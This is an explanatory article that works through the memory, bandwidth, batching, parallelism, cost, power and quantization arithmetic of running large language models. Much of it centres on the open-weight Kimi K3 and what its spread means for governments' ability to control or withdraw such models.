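# The hardware needed to run a frontier AI model, and how widely it can be spread

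## What it takes to run a large language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, uses billions of stored numbers to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. The stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. During training, a developer's computers adjust them over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. After that, the weights are a large file, and anyone who has the file and a machine that can hold it can run the model. Some developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access to the output. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

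Most people reach a model over the internet. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT and its competitors run in cloud data centers because they need so much memory and computing power. This matters for policy because a company that runs a model in a few known buildings can refuse a customer, keep records of use, or turn the machines off, and a government that knows the addresses can order it to do any of these. Nobody has that control over a model stored on ten thousand private computers, provided those computers can run it. Whether they can depends mostly on their hardware, and fairly simple arithmetic answers much of the question.

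### Memory

A model handles text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* estimates that a book of about 200 pages contains 64,000 tokens. Each token enters the model as a list of thousands of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, often 80 or more in a large model. Each layer has two main parts. Attention draws in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately.

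In a dense model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many alternative feed-forward parts (the experts) in most of its layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them (the active parameters) for any single token. These figures come from a blackboard lecture by Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026). Using fewer parameters reduces the reading and calculation needed for each token, but memory still has to hold all of them because the next token may need any of them.

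The memory in question is the fast kind that sits next to the processor on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common data center accelerator, has 80 GB of it and can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to the datasheet from NVIDIA. That reading speed is the chip's memory bandwidth. The memory a model needs is:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + (KV cache per conversation × number of conversations)

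The weights of a dense model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB of memory at 16 bits each, a common precision. At 4 bits each, they take up 35 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it makes them somewhat less precise.

The second term comes from the KV cache. For each token, the attention part of every layer calculates two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to process all later tokens. Recalculating them for the whole text at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the server stores them in this cache. Its size is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number, where the heads are parallel units of attention. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) works this out for a typical 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number,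 the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 42.9 GB for a single conversation of 128K tokens.

A hundred shorter conversations, at 32K tokens each, together take about a terabyte, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). The table adds the two terms and gives, in brackets, the number of H100s that could hold the total, not counting working space.

| What the memory holds | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
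|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 140 GB (2) | 35 GB (1) |
| Weights and one 32K-token conversation | 151 GB (2) | 46 GB (1) |
| Weights and 100 such conversations | 1,214 GB (16) | 1,109 GB (14) |

Quantizing the weights halves the hardware needed to serve one user but saves little on a busy server, where the cached keys and values from conversations take up most of the memory. Model design can shrink this cache too. According to figures in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the cache at 128,000 tokens takes 104.9 GB on the older Llama-2-13B and 8.8 GB on the much larger DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V2's cache is smaller because it stores a compressed version of the keys and values.

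### Prefill and decode

A model generates a response in two phases, which strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. In decode, it generates the response one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers.

Take decode first. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to fetch every active weight from memory, do one multiplication and one addition with it, and move on to the next. The fetching takes far longer than the sums. So there is a ceiling:

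top speed for one user, in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A single H100 running the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most about 96 tokens per second (3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth ÷ 35 GB of weights). A 32K-token conversation lowers that limit to 73, because the chip must also read the KV cache for each token. At 16 bits, two H100s reading half the model each in parallel can generate at most 48. Each token takes 140 billion operations (two per parameter), and Lockwood lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two chips therefore need 0.07 milliseconds per token for arithmetic and 21 milliseconds to read the weights, so their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

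Prefill is limited by computing power. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the same 21 milliseconds of reading from memory serves all 8,000, while the arithmetic takes more than half a second. Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, describes a demonstration in which the company EXO Labs connected two desktop machines. The Nvidia machine has about four times the Mac's computing power and a third of its memory bandwidth. EXO ran prefill on the Nvidia machine, sent the KV cache over a cable, and generated the answer on the Mac, for a 2.8-fold speedup.

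Real chips fall short of the decode ceiling, and the shortfall is larger on faster chips. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia cards with a single user. With one of these models and a short context, the L4, a modest card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100 reached only 27%. Part of the reason is that the host computer has to launch a long series of small operations for every token, and faster memory leaves less reading time to hide that delay. When Chen recorded the series once and replayed it, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. With the best available fix for each card, the L4 took 17 milliseconds per token and the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, took 12. The comparison favors the L4, which ran 4-bit weights while the H100 ran 16-bit ones. Still, for somebody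 running a small model alone, cheap hardware is slower by much less than its lower bandwidth would suggest.

### Why the hundredth user is cheap

A chip that spends nearly all its time fetching weights for one user can use each fetch for many users instead. Servers do this by grouping requests into a batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the KV cache, because each conversation has its own cache that the chip must read separately.

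Four H100s running the 16-bit model together hold 320 GB and read 13.4 terabytes per second. If each conversation is 4,000 tokens long, with a KV cache of 1.3 GB, a single user requires the chips to read 141 GB per token, which takes 10.5 milliseconds. With a hundred users, the chips read 271 GB per step, which takes 20 milliseconds and produces a hundred tokens, so the machine time per token drops to 0.2 milliseconds. The hundredth user adds about 0.1 milliseconds to each step, roughly a hundredth of the time needed for the first. However, each user now gets about 50 tokens per second, compared with 95 for a single user.

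The gains from batching stop when the arithmetic, which grows with every user, takes as long as reading the weights. If we ignore the KV cache, an H100 running a dense 16-bit model reaches that point at a batch of about 300, and Pope finds this number fairly stable across generations of chips. A mixture-of-experts model needs a bigger batch because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens. For DeepSeek, Pope multiplies the 300 by eight and gets a batch of 2,000 or more, but his parameter counts for DeepSeek-V3 imply a factor of about 19 and a batch closer to 6,000. At 2,000 conversations, the system writes around 128,000 tokens per second, which he puts at a thousandth of the traffic Google has announced for Gemini. Without any batching, he says, the cost can be a thousand times higher.

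Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. With 8,000-token prompts, writing 1,000 tokens for every user in a large batch takes 868 milliseconds to read the weights, plus half a millisecond per user. Each user therefore takes up 2.7 milliseconds of rack time in a batch of 400 and 1.5 in a batch of 870, beyond which larger batches save no more time per user. With 25,000-token prompts, that limit falls to 130 users. These figures are for ideal conditions. When Epoch AI fitted its timing model to real test runs, the racks achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth and 65% of their rated arithmetic speed.

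"The hardware needed to run a model" can mean two different things. The smallest installation is the least hardware that can hold the model and produce answers. The efficient installation is the hardware that serves many users at the lowest cost per token. It is much larger, partly because big batches fill memory with conversations. Even for a model of 32 billion parameters, whose 16-bit weights take 64 GB, 512 short conversations need another 133 GB, according to *PipeMax* (2026). Goedecke's *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally* is about this gap. The gap favors commercial operators with a lot of traffic, though a fair number of companies could reach a thousandth of Gemini's traffic. A rule that covers only large commercial clusters would miss someone who wants a single copy for private use and doesn't mind paying far more per token, because that person doesn't need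 the efficient installation.

### Splitting one copy over many chips

A model too big for one chip has to be split across several, and the way it is split determines how often the chips must exchange data.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the chips, which work on the same token simultaneously, so their bandwidths add up. The figure of 48 tokens per second on two H100s was based on this arrangement. But each chip computes only part of the result, so the chips must combine their parts twice in every layer, after attention and after the feed-forward part. In an 80-layer model, that is 160 exchanges per token. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that communication could take 30–40% of decoding time, even though the chips were in the same machine and connected by very fast links.

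Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. The first chip computes the first block of layers and passes its result to the second chip, which computes the next block. *RPEG* (2026) counts one fewer hand-off per token than there are stages, so four chips need three. A single user's token visits the chips in turn while the others wait, so two H100s arranged this way would give a lone user at most 24 tokens per second instead of 48. As Pope summarizes it, pipelining saves memory on each chip but does not save time. The chips stay busy only when there is enough work in the pipeline, and prefill supplies plenty. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports that on Kimi K3, a much larger successor to K2.6, the software group LMSYS cut long prompts into chunks and overlapped 91% of the hand-off time with computation.

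Mixture-of-experts models allow another way to split the model, expert parallelism, which gives each chip some of the experts in every layer. Each expert layer then needs two exchanges, one to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and one to return the results, and either exchange can involve any pair of chips. This works well inside a rack, where a chip in Nvidia's current systems can send 900 GB per second to its neighbors, compared with only 100 GB per second beyond the rack, according to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Pope therefore recommends keeping each expert layer within one rack and splitting the model by layers when it needs several racks.

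If the machines were in different cities and every message took 20 milliseconds, the 160 exchanges of tensor parallelism would add 3.2 seconds to each token. A four-stage pipeline would add 0.08 seconds, because it needs only three hand-offs and one message to bring the new token back to the start. Of these ways to divide the model, only splitting it between layers leaves a usable speed over ordinary internet connections.

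### What it means for a model to be spread

People who say that a model is "spread widely" or "decentralized" can mean any of three things, and they have different consequences for control.

A company can load a full copy of its model in each of many data centers, for example thirty. Each copy handles requests independently, so a fire in one data center would reduce the company's total capacity but leave the other copies running. The company can also shut down all thirty in an afternoon.

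One copy of a model may be split among many machines, each holding a block of its layers. This lets people with small computers run a model that none of them could hold alone. But the copy stops working if any block is lost, unless another machine has the same block.

Many independent owners may instead each control a working copy. This makes a model hard to withdraw because no single order reaches all of them, though the difficulty is a matter of degree. LMSYS thanks seven cloud companies for serving Kimi K3 on its software. Seven owners are harder to stop than one, but they are all registered businesses with data centers, and a government could send orders to the ones in its jurisdiction.

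Running a model also takes much less computation and communication than training one. Running takes about two arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per active parameter per token. Training takes about six, and it repeats them over trillions of tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 135 years on one H100 at full speed. Under tensor parallelism, training needs four exchanges per layer where running needs two, by the count in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025). Machines that train separate copies of the model also have to reconcile their changes to the weights.

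Improving a finished model takes more hardware than running it, but less than training one from scratch. LMSYS ran Kimi K3 on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but used 64 to train it further. It needed that many even with LoRA, which reduces the hardware required by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. After twelve hours of training, the model solved 23 of 30 competition mathematics problems, up from 13, under a tight limit on the length of its answers. Somebody with only eight chips could keep using the downloaded model indefinitely, but would need more hardware, or a less demanding method, to improve it in the same way.

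## Kimi K3 in a data center

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot work out what hardware those models need. They can for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026 and released for download on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and several groups have published measurements from running it. Those measurements are a better guide to closed models the closer K3 comes to them in ability.

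### How close K3 is to the closed models

In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model it had tested. Outside testers broadly agreed. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave K3 57.1 points, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for Sol, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next-highest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

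K3 comes closer to its rivals on some tasks than on others. In the benchmark table of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, K3 roughly matches both rivals on work in a computer terminal (88.3%, against 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for Sol). It trails Sol on a set of research-level physics problems, 23.4% to 32.3%. K3 beats Fable 5 on very long programming jobs, 42% to 35%, but that lead is uncertain because Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks in Moonshot's runs.

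Estimates of the lag since then vary with the skill tested. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on that index at five points by September 1.

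Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than on the general indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag, about seven months, for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. A government that worries mainly about hacking therefore has about twice the warning time that the general indexes suggest, but still only half a year.

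K3.1 Pro should need the same hardware as K3. Moonshot published its weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that teaches an already trained model to do particular kinds of work. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟's Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), gives the same 104 billion active parameters. It adds that Moonshot replaced some attention layers with sparse ones so that long texts take less computation to process. That may lower the running costs, but the weights take up as much space as K3's if Moonshot stored them in the same format.

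Benchmarks can overstate how well a model works in practice. In the same report, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of terminal work but placed only thirteenth in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions.

K3 shows that a model with ability close to that of Fable 5 and Sol fits on the hardware described below. None of this shows how large those two models are, and either could be larger or smaller than K3.

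### Where the 1.56 terabytes come from

K3 has 93 layers, 92 of which contain experts. Each of those 92 layers has 896 routed experts and two shared experts. Every token uses both shared experts and 16 routed experts chosen by the router. A routed expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. Across all 92 layers, the routed experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model.

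Moonshot stores the routed experts in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight on average. It trained the model with this precision during the later part of training, so the 4-bit version is the original and not a compressed copy. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists attention, the shared experts and a few other parts as unquantized.

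| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1,446.5 GB |
| Everything else | 57 billion | 16 | 114.4 GB |
| Whole model | 2,780 billion | | 1,560.9 GB |

AMD (2026) got the same sizes by adding up all 497,220 blocks of numbers in the download. Some sources give the figure 1.42, which is the size of the same file in tebibytes (TiB), a unit about 10% larger than the terabyte.

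To generate each token, the chips read 16 routed experts in each of 92 layers, a total of 49 billion parameters or 26 GB. They also read nearly all of the rest of the model, about 56 billion parameters or 111 GB. Routed experts therefore account for less than a fifth of the data read, even though they take up 93% of the memory.

### Which machines can hold it

Chip memory comes in binary gigabytes (GiB), which are 7% larger than ordinary ones. In that unit the weights take up 1,454.

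| Chips | Usable memory per chip | Total | Left over after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 180 GiB | 1,440 GiB | none (14 GiB short) |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 277 GiB | 2,216 GiB | 762 GiB |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 288 GiB | 2,304 GiB | 850 GiB |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 180 GiB | 2,880 GiB | 1,426 GiB |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 79 GiB | 2,534 GiB | 1,080 GiB |

On paper, eight B200s have 1% too little memory to hold the model's weights. The shortfall is larger in practice because some parts of the model aren't split among chips, so each chip needs its own copy. On AMD's eight chips, each chip holds 191 GiB of weights, compared with 182 GiB if they were split evenly. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, accordingly gives a minimum of 16 chips for the B200 and eight for the B300 or MI355X.

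The vLLM team writes that K3 barely fits in one eight-chip B300 server. AMD's calculation leaves more room, with 83 GiB free on every chip even after a million-token conversation. The two probably assume different users, since 83 GiB is plenty for one person but very little for a business with hundreds of customers. AMD's figure also leaves out working space, and AMD tested the model only on 1,319 grade-school math problems, with texts of at most 16,000 tokens.

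Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022 and isn't on vLLM's list of minimum hardware, but the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on it. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a run on 32 H100s in four rented machines connected by ordinary Ethernet. H100s can't multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so they had to convert each block of weights as they used it. The model came online eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software.

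Nineteen H100s have enough memory to hold the weights. Hyperstack needed 32 because it used only tensor parallelism, which meant the number of chips had to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Only powers of two up to 32 do that, and 16 H100s have too little memory. Splitting the model by layers as well would allow other numbers, such as 24, though the guide presents 32 as the only option. The recipes in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* include a combined layout of this kind for 16 chips.

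### The memory a million-token conversation adds

K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once, about sixteen 200-page books. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the KV cache for a text that long would take 344 GB. K3 needs far less because 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which doesn't store anything per token. A KDA layer keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it as each token arrives. The other 24 layers store compressed keys and values, 576 numbers per token in each layer, so that the model can still look up exact passages. For a full-length conversation that makes:

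1,048,576 tokens × 576 numbers × 24 layers = 14.5 billion numbers

These take up 14.5 GB at 8 bits each and 29 GB at 16 bits. AMD also gets 14.5 GB with an 8-bit cache, though its table mislabels the numbers as 16-bit. The KDA summaries add 54 MB per chip, regardless of conversation length. Temporary working data brings the 8-bit total to 15.5 GB per chip.

That figure is per chip because the compressed cache has no separate heads to divide among the chips. Under tensor parallelism, each of the eight chips stores the whole cache, so the copies take up 116 GB in total. LMSYS removed the duplication on eight of Nvidia's GB300s (the B300 chip in a rack-scale system) by having each chip store the cache for only every eighth token, which requires one extra exchange between chips in each of those 24 layers. Capacity rose from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million, or from one full-length conversation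 to eleven.

Hyperstack's server could run K3, but not with the full context it advertised. It reported a maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, and the guide calls the million-token window intact. The server's log shows that the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens, or about two books at most, shared among all users. Even with all the free memory on each card, the cache would have held only about 540,000 tokens at the same precision.

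### Speed for a single user

LMSYS measured about 113 tokens per second for one user on GB300 chips. The vLLM team got 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s, with prompts of around 8,000 tokens, and 118 on sixteen.

Doubling the number of chips increased speed by only 6%, so memory bandwidth can't be what limits K3 here. Eight chips that each read 8 terabytes per second could fetch the 137 GB needed for one token in about 2 milliseconds, which would allow about 470 tokens per second. The measured speed is a quarter of that. LMSYS attributes the gap to the long chain of small operations in 185 attention and expert blocks, and to the waiting each time the chips combine their results. Its engineers raised the speed from 44 to 113 tokens per second on the same hardware by merging operations and speeding up the exchanges between chips. They released the code for free, so anyone with eight such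 chips can get the same improvement.

Both teams increased speed further with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each reading of the weights now yields several tokens, with no change in output quality. LMSYS reached 423 tokens per second. The vLLM team reached 331 on eight chips and 370 on sixteen.

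These speeds are for predictable text. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted 4.7 tokens per step in coding and similar work but only 2.6 in creative writing. If each step takes equally long, the eight-chip speed of 331 tokens per second would fall to about 180 for a story. Both speeds are far above reading pace, but users must also wait while K3 writes a great deal of hidden reasoning before it answers.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips when eight will do

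The smallest installation has eight chips. In its announcement, Moonshot AI recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators" because K3 runs more efficiently on these larger groups of chips, which are connected by very fast links.

K3 needs a large batch mainly because it has so many experts. Each token uses only one in 56 of them, so K3 would need about 17,000 conversations at once, compared with about 300 for a dense model. K3's 4-bit weights are quicker to read, which might halve the 17,000.

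Eight B300s have far too little memory for a batch of 17,000 conversations. The KDA summaries take 0.43 GB per conversation across all the chips, so the batch needs 7.3 TB before the server caches any tokens, and eight B300s have only about 0.7 TB to spare. With 64 chips, each one holds only 14 of the 896 experts in every layer. Even if every chip keeps its own copy of all the other parts, the group has about 10 TB left for conversations. That would fit the summaries and roughly 6,400 tokens of cache per conversation, so a full batch becomes possible at around 64 chips.

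The fast links matter because each of the 92 expert layers needs two exchanges between chips, and these exchanges run about nine times as fast inside a rack as between racks. The vLLM team warns that the network can still slow responses to each user when the experts are spread across many chips.

LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens per second per chip when serving many users on 32 GB300s, with two groups of eight chips handling prefill and two handling decode. This figure isn't directly comparable with 113 because it is total throughput, which normally counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and reading a token takes far less chip time. With one prefill group feeding four decode groups, throughput per chip was lower, but each user got more than 86 tokens per second.

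In a harder test, LMSYS replayed real sessions of coding agents, programs that work through long tasks and build up histories of 100,000 tokens or more. With the duplicated cache, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. With the cache spread over the chips, the same eight GB300s handled 48 sessions and wrote 541 tokens per second in total, or about 11 per session. That would be enough for a software team but not for a company with thousands of customers.

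Commercial services accept lower speeds per user so they can run large batches. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's output speed as a paid service at 32.9 tokens per second. That is less than a third of the speed a lone user gets on eight chips.

### Price and electricity

In July 2026 Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the 32 H100s, or $2 per chip. This was the spot rate, at which Hyperstack can take the machines back when another customer needs them. At that price, a year of continuous use costs about $560,000.

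This is poor value for a single user. Even if the H100s matched the GB300s' 113 tokens per second, which is unlikely with older chips and Ethernet between the machines, one person generating text nonstop would pay $157 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens for output from its own service, plus up to $3 per million for input. Private use therefore costs at least ten times as much per token, and more when the machines sit idle. But someone who needs K3 only for an afternoon can run it for a few hundred dollars.

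Buying makes more sense than renting for steady use. Servers with eight B200 or B300 chips sold for about half a million dollars in 2025, close to what it costs to rent the H100s for a year. They are ordinary commercial products. Dell, for example, sells the XE9780 server with B300 chips and lists K3 as compatible with it.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip B300 server at about 14 kilowatts, roughly what a dozen American homes use on average. Running it all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $12,000, plus cooling. The 32 H100s draw up to 700 watts each, or 22 kilowatts for the chips alone. Sixty-four B300s would need about 110 kilowatts, which requires a proper data center. A single eight-chip server would not stand out on an office building's electricity bill, so a government could not find private copies of K3 running on such servers by their power use.

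Hyperstack also controls any copy that runs on its rented servers, whereas someone who owns a server in a basement depends on nobody, except perhaps the manufacturer for repairs.

### How often the chips fail

The best-known record of failures is from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions. That is one for every 51,000 hours of chip time, or one per chip every 5.8 years. If failures are independent and every chip is equally likely to cause one, the time between them depends only on the number of chips:

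| Installation | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 8 chips | 264 days |
| 32 chips | 66 days |
| 64 chips | 33 days |

This is a rough guide. Meta's count includes network and software faults, which may be less common in a single server than in a cluster of thousands. But B300s draw about twice as much power as H100s, and the extra heat could cause more failures.

Many interruptions need only a restart, which may take about as long as Hyperstack's eleven minutes. If a chip dies, the seven remaining B300s have enough memory for the weights, but the model's 96 attention heads can't be divided evenly among them, so the copy stays down until the owner replaces the chip or splits the model by layers instead. An operator with 64 chips would face this decision more often but would also be more likely to have spares and staff on hand.

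Even if a dead chip had caused every interruption in Meta's record, an eight-chip installation would need only one or two replacements a year. If manufacturers stopped selling to its owner, the owner could keep K3 running for several years with a small stock of spare chips.

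## Compressing Kimi K3 to fewer bits per weight

Moonshot's 1.56 TB file needs at least eight B300s. Running K3 on less hardware requires shrinking the file, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), uploaded on July 28, the day after Moonshot released the weights, is 40% smaller than the original. By early September, Featherless, a company that sells access to open-weight models, was listing a version 62% smaller. How much of K3's ability survives is much harder to check than the file sizes, and most of the published evidence is indirect.

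### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. In MXFP4, the format of K3's routed experts, a 4-bit code holds a sign and one of eight sizes, which *AllotNet* (2026) lists as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real weights are usually far smaller than 0.5, so the converter first divides each block of 32 neighboring weights by a shared scale, always a power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.090. Dividing by 1/64 turns it into 5.76, just under the top level. This is what happens to it and three of its neighbors:

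| Original weight | After dividing by 1/64 | Nearest level | Value the model will use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.0938 |
| −0.041 | −2.62 | −3 | −0.0469 |
| 0.019 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the rounded values are off by about 8% (root-mean-square error divided by root-mean-square weight). One large weight in the block can make the error much worse. If the block also contained a weight of 0.7, the scale would have to rise to 1/8, and the same four weights would round to 0.0625, −0.0625, 0 and 0.

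Smaller blocks limit that damage but require more scales. MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit to each 4-bit weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same sixteen codes but stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Unlike MXFP4's scales, NVFP4's need not be powers of two.

K3 keeps everything except the routed experts at 16 bits. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts model that does the same because the routed experts account for most of the parameters.

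### Rounding during training

A developer can round a model's weights after training, which is called post-training quantization, or train the model with rounded weights, which is called quantization-aware training. Rounding after training takes little compute. One person converted K3 in under three hours on a single machine, after eleven hours of preparatory measurements. But the model hasn't been trained to adjust to the rounding.

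In quantization-aware training, the developer's computers keep a precise copy of each weight. At every step they round the weights, run the model with the rounded values, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the precise copy. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope that training follows is zero almost everywhere. *InfiX-V1* handles this with a standard method called the straight-through estimator, which calculates the adjustment as if the rounding had not happened. Over many steps, the weights move to values where rounding does less harm.

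Moonshot AI trained K3 this way from supervised fine-tuning onward. In that stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns from worked examples. The training also used 8-bit activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

Rounding a model's weights after training can lower its test scores by several points more than training it with rounding in place. *KBBQ* (2026) presents a method for transforming weights before rounding them, and reports tests on four small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with weights and activations both rounded to 4 bits after training. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models scored 0.5 to 7.1 points higher with this method than with plain rounding, so plain rounding must have lowered the score of the worst-hit model, Qwen3-8B, by around 7 points or more. Google trained versions of its Gemma 3 models with 4-bit rounding in place. On MMLU, a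 broad multiple-choice exam, Unsloth (2026) measured 67.07% for the 12-billion-parameter version against 67.15% at 16 bits, and 70.64% against 71.5% for the 27-billion one. The comparison somewhat favors Gemma, because its models are larger and because the *KBBQ* tests rounded activations as well as weights, which is harder.

### Why K3 has less left to give

Weights stored at 16 bits take up a good deal more space than they need. *Unweight* (Galicer, Nikulin and Branch) describes how Cloudflare made a model 22% smaller with no loss of quality. Rounding the weights to fewer bits shrinks a model much further. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, so the error stays tiny for many bits and then grows quickly. By that rule, going from 4 bits to 3 adds about twice as much error as going all the way from 16 to 5.

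K3's experts start at fewer bits per weight than those of the previous generation, K2, so compression shrinks K3 less. Moonshot released K2 at a little over 8 bits per weight. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models and software for running them, lists a version cut from 1.09 TB to 230 GB, or by 80%. Unsloth's smallest K3 is only 62% smaller than the original. Both compressed models are below 2 bits per weight, and a 16-bit model compressed to the same level would shrink by almost 90%.

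K3's remaining 16-bit parts are too small for compressing them to save much space. Unsloth rounded most of them to 8 bits in a 1.51 TB version, which made the file 3% smaller with no measurable effect on K3's predictions. Saving more requires storing the experts' weights in fewer bits.

### Three bits and fewer

A weight rounded by itself to 3 bits can take only eight values. Vector quantization uses the same space more efficiently by rounding several weights together. The converter takes groups of eight neighboring weights and computes a codebook of 256 typical groups. It stores each group as the number of the closest entry, which takes 8 bits. The match is rough, so a second codebook of 256 entries encodes the remaining difference, and a third encodes what is left after that. Each group of eight weights is therefore stored as three 8-bit numbers, or 3 bits per weight.

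WASTE, a program that runs K3 from a laptop's disk, stores the experts this way. The details come from a code review that the AI model Qwen3.6-27B wrote for a user, in a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page. Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* gives the converted model's size as 982 GB, but these must be binary gigabytes, equal to 1,054 ordinary gigabytes.

The table compares this with the other published versions. The fourth column is the size of the weights divided by the 180 GiB of usable memory on a B200, not counting the memory needed for conversations or working space. The last column shows how often the compressed model's most likely next token matched the original's, where someone measured it.

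| Version | Size | Bits per weight, whole model | B200s that could hold it | Same next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's original | 1,561 GB | 4.5 | 9 | 100% |
| WASTE | 1,054 GB | 3.0 | 6 | |
| Kimi-K3 GGUF | 929 GB | 2.7 | 5 | |
| Unsloth, "2-bit XL" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 5 | 90.4% |
| Unsloth, "2-bit XXS" | 711 GB | 2.0 | 4 | 84.1% |
| Unsloth, "1-bit S" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 4 | 78.9% |
| qtum, fewer experts | 540 GB | 1.7 | 3 | |

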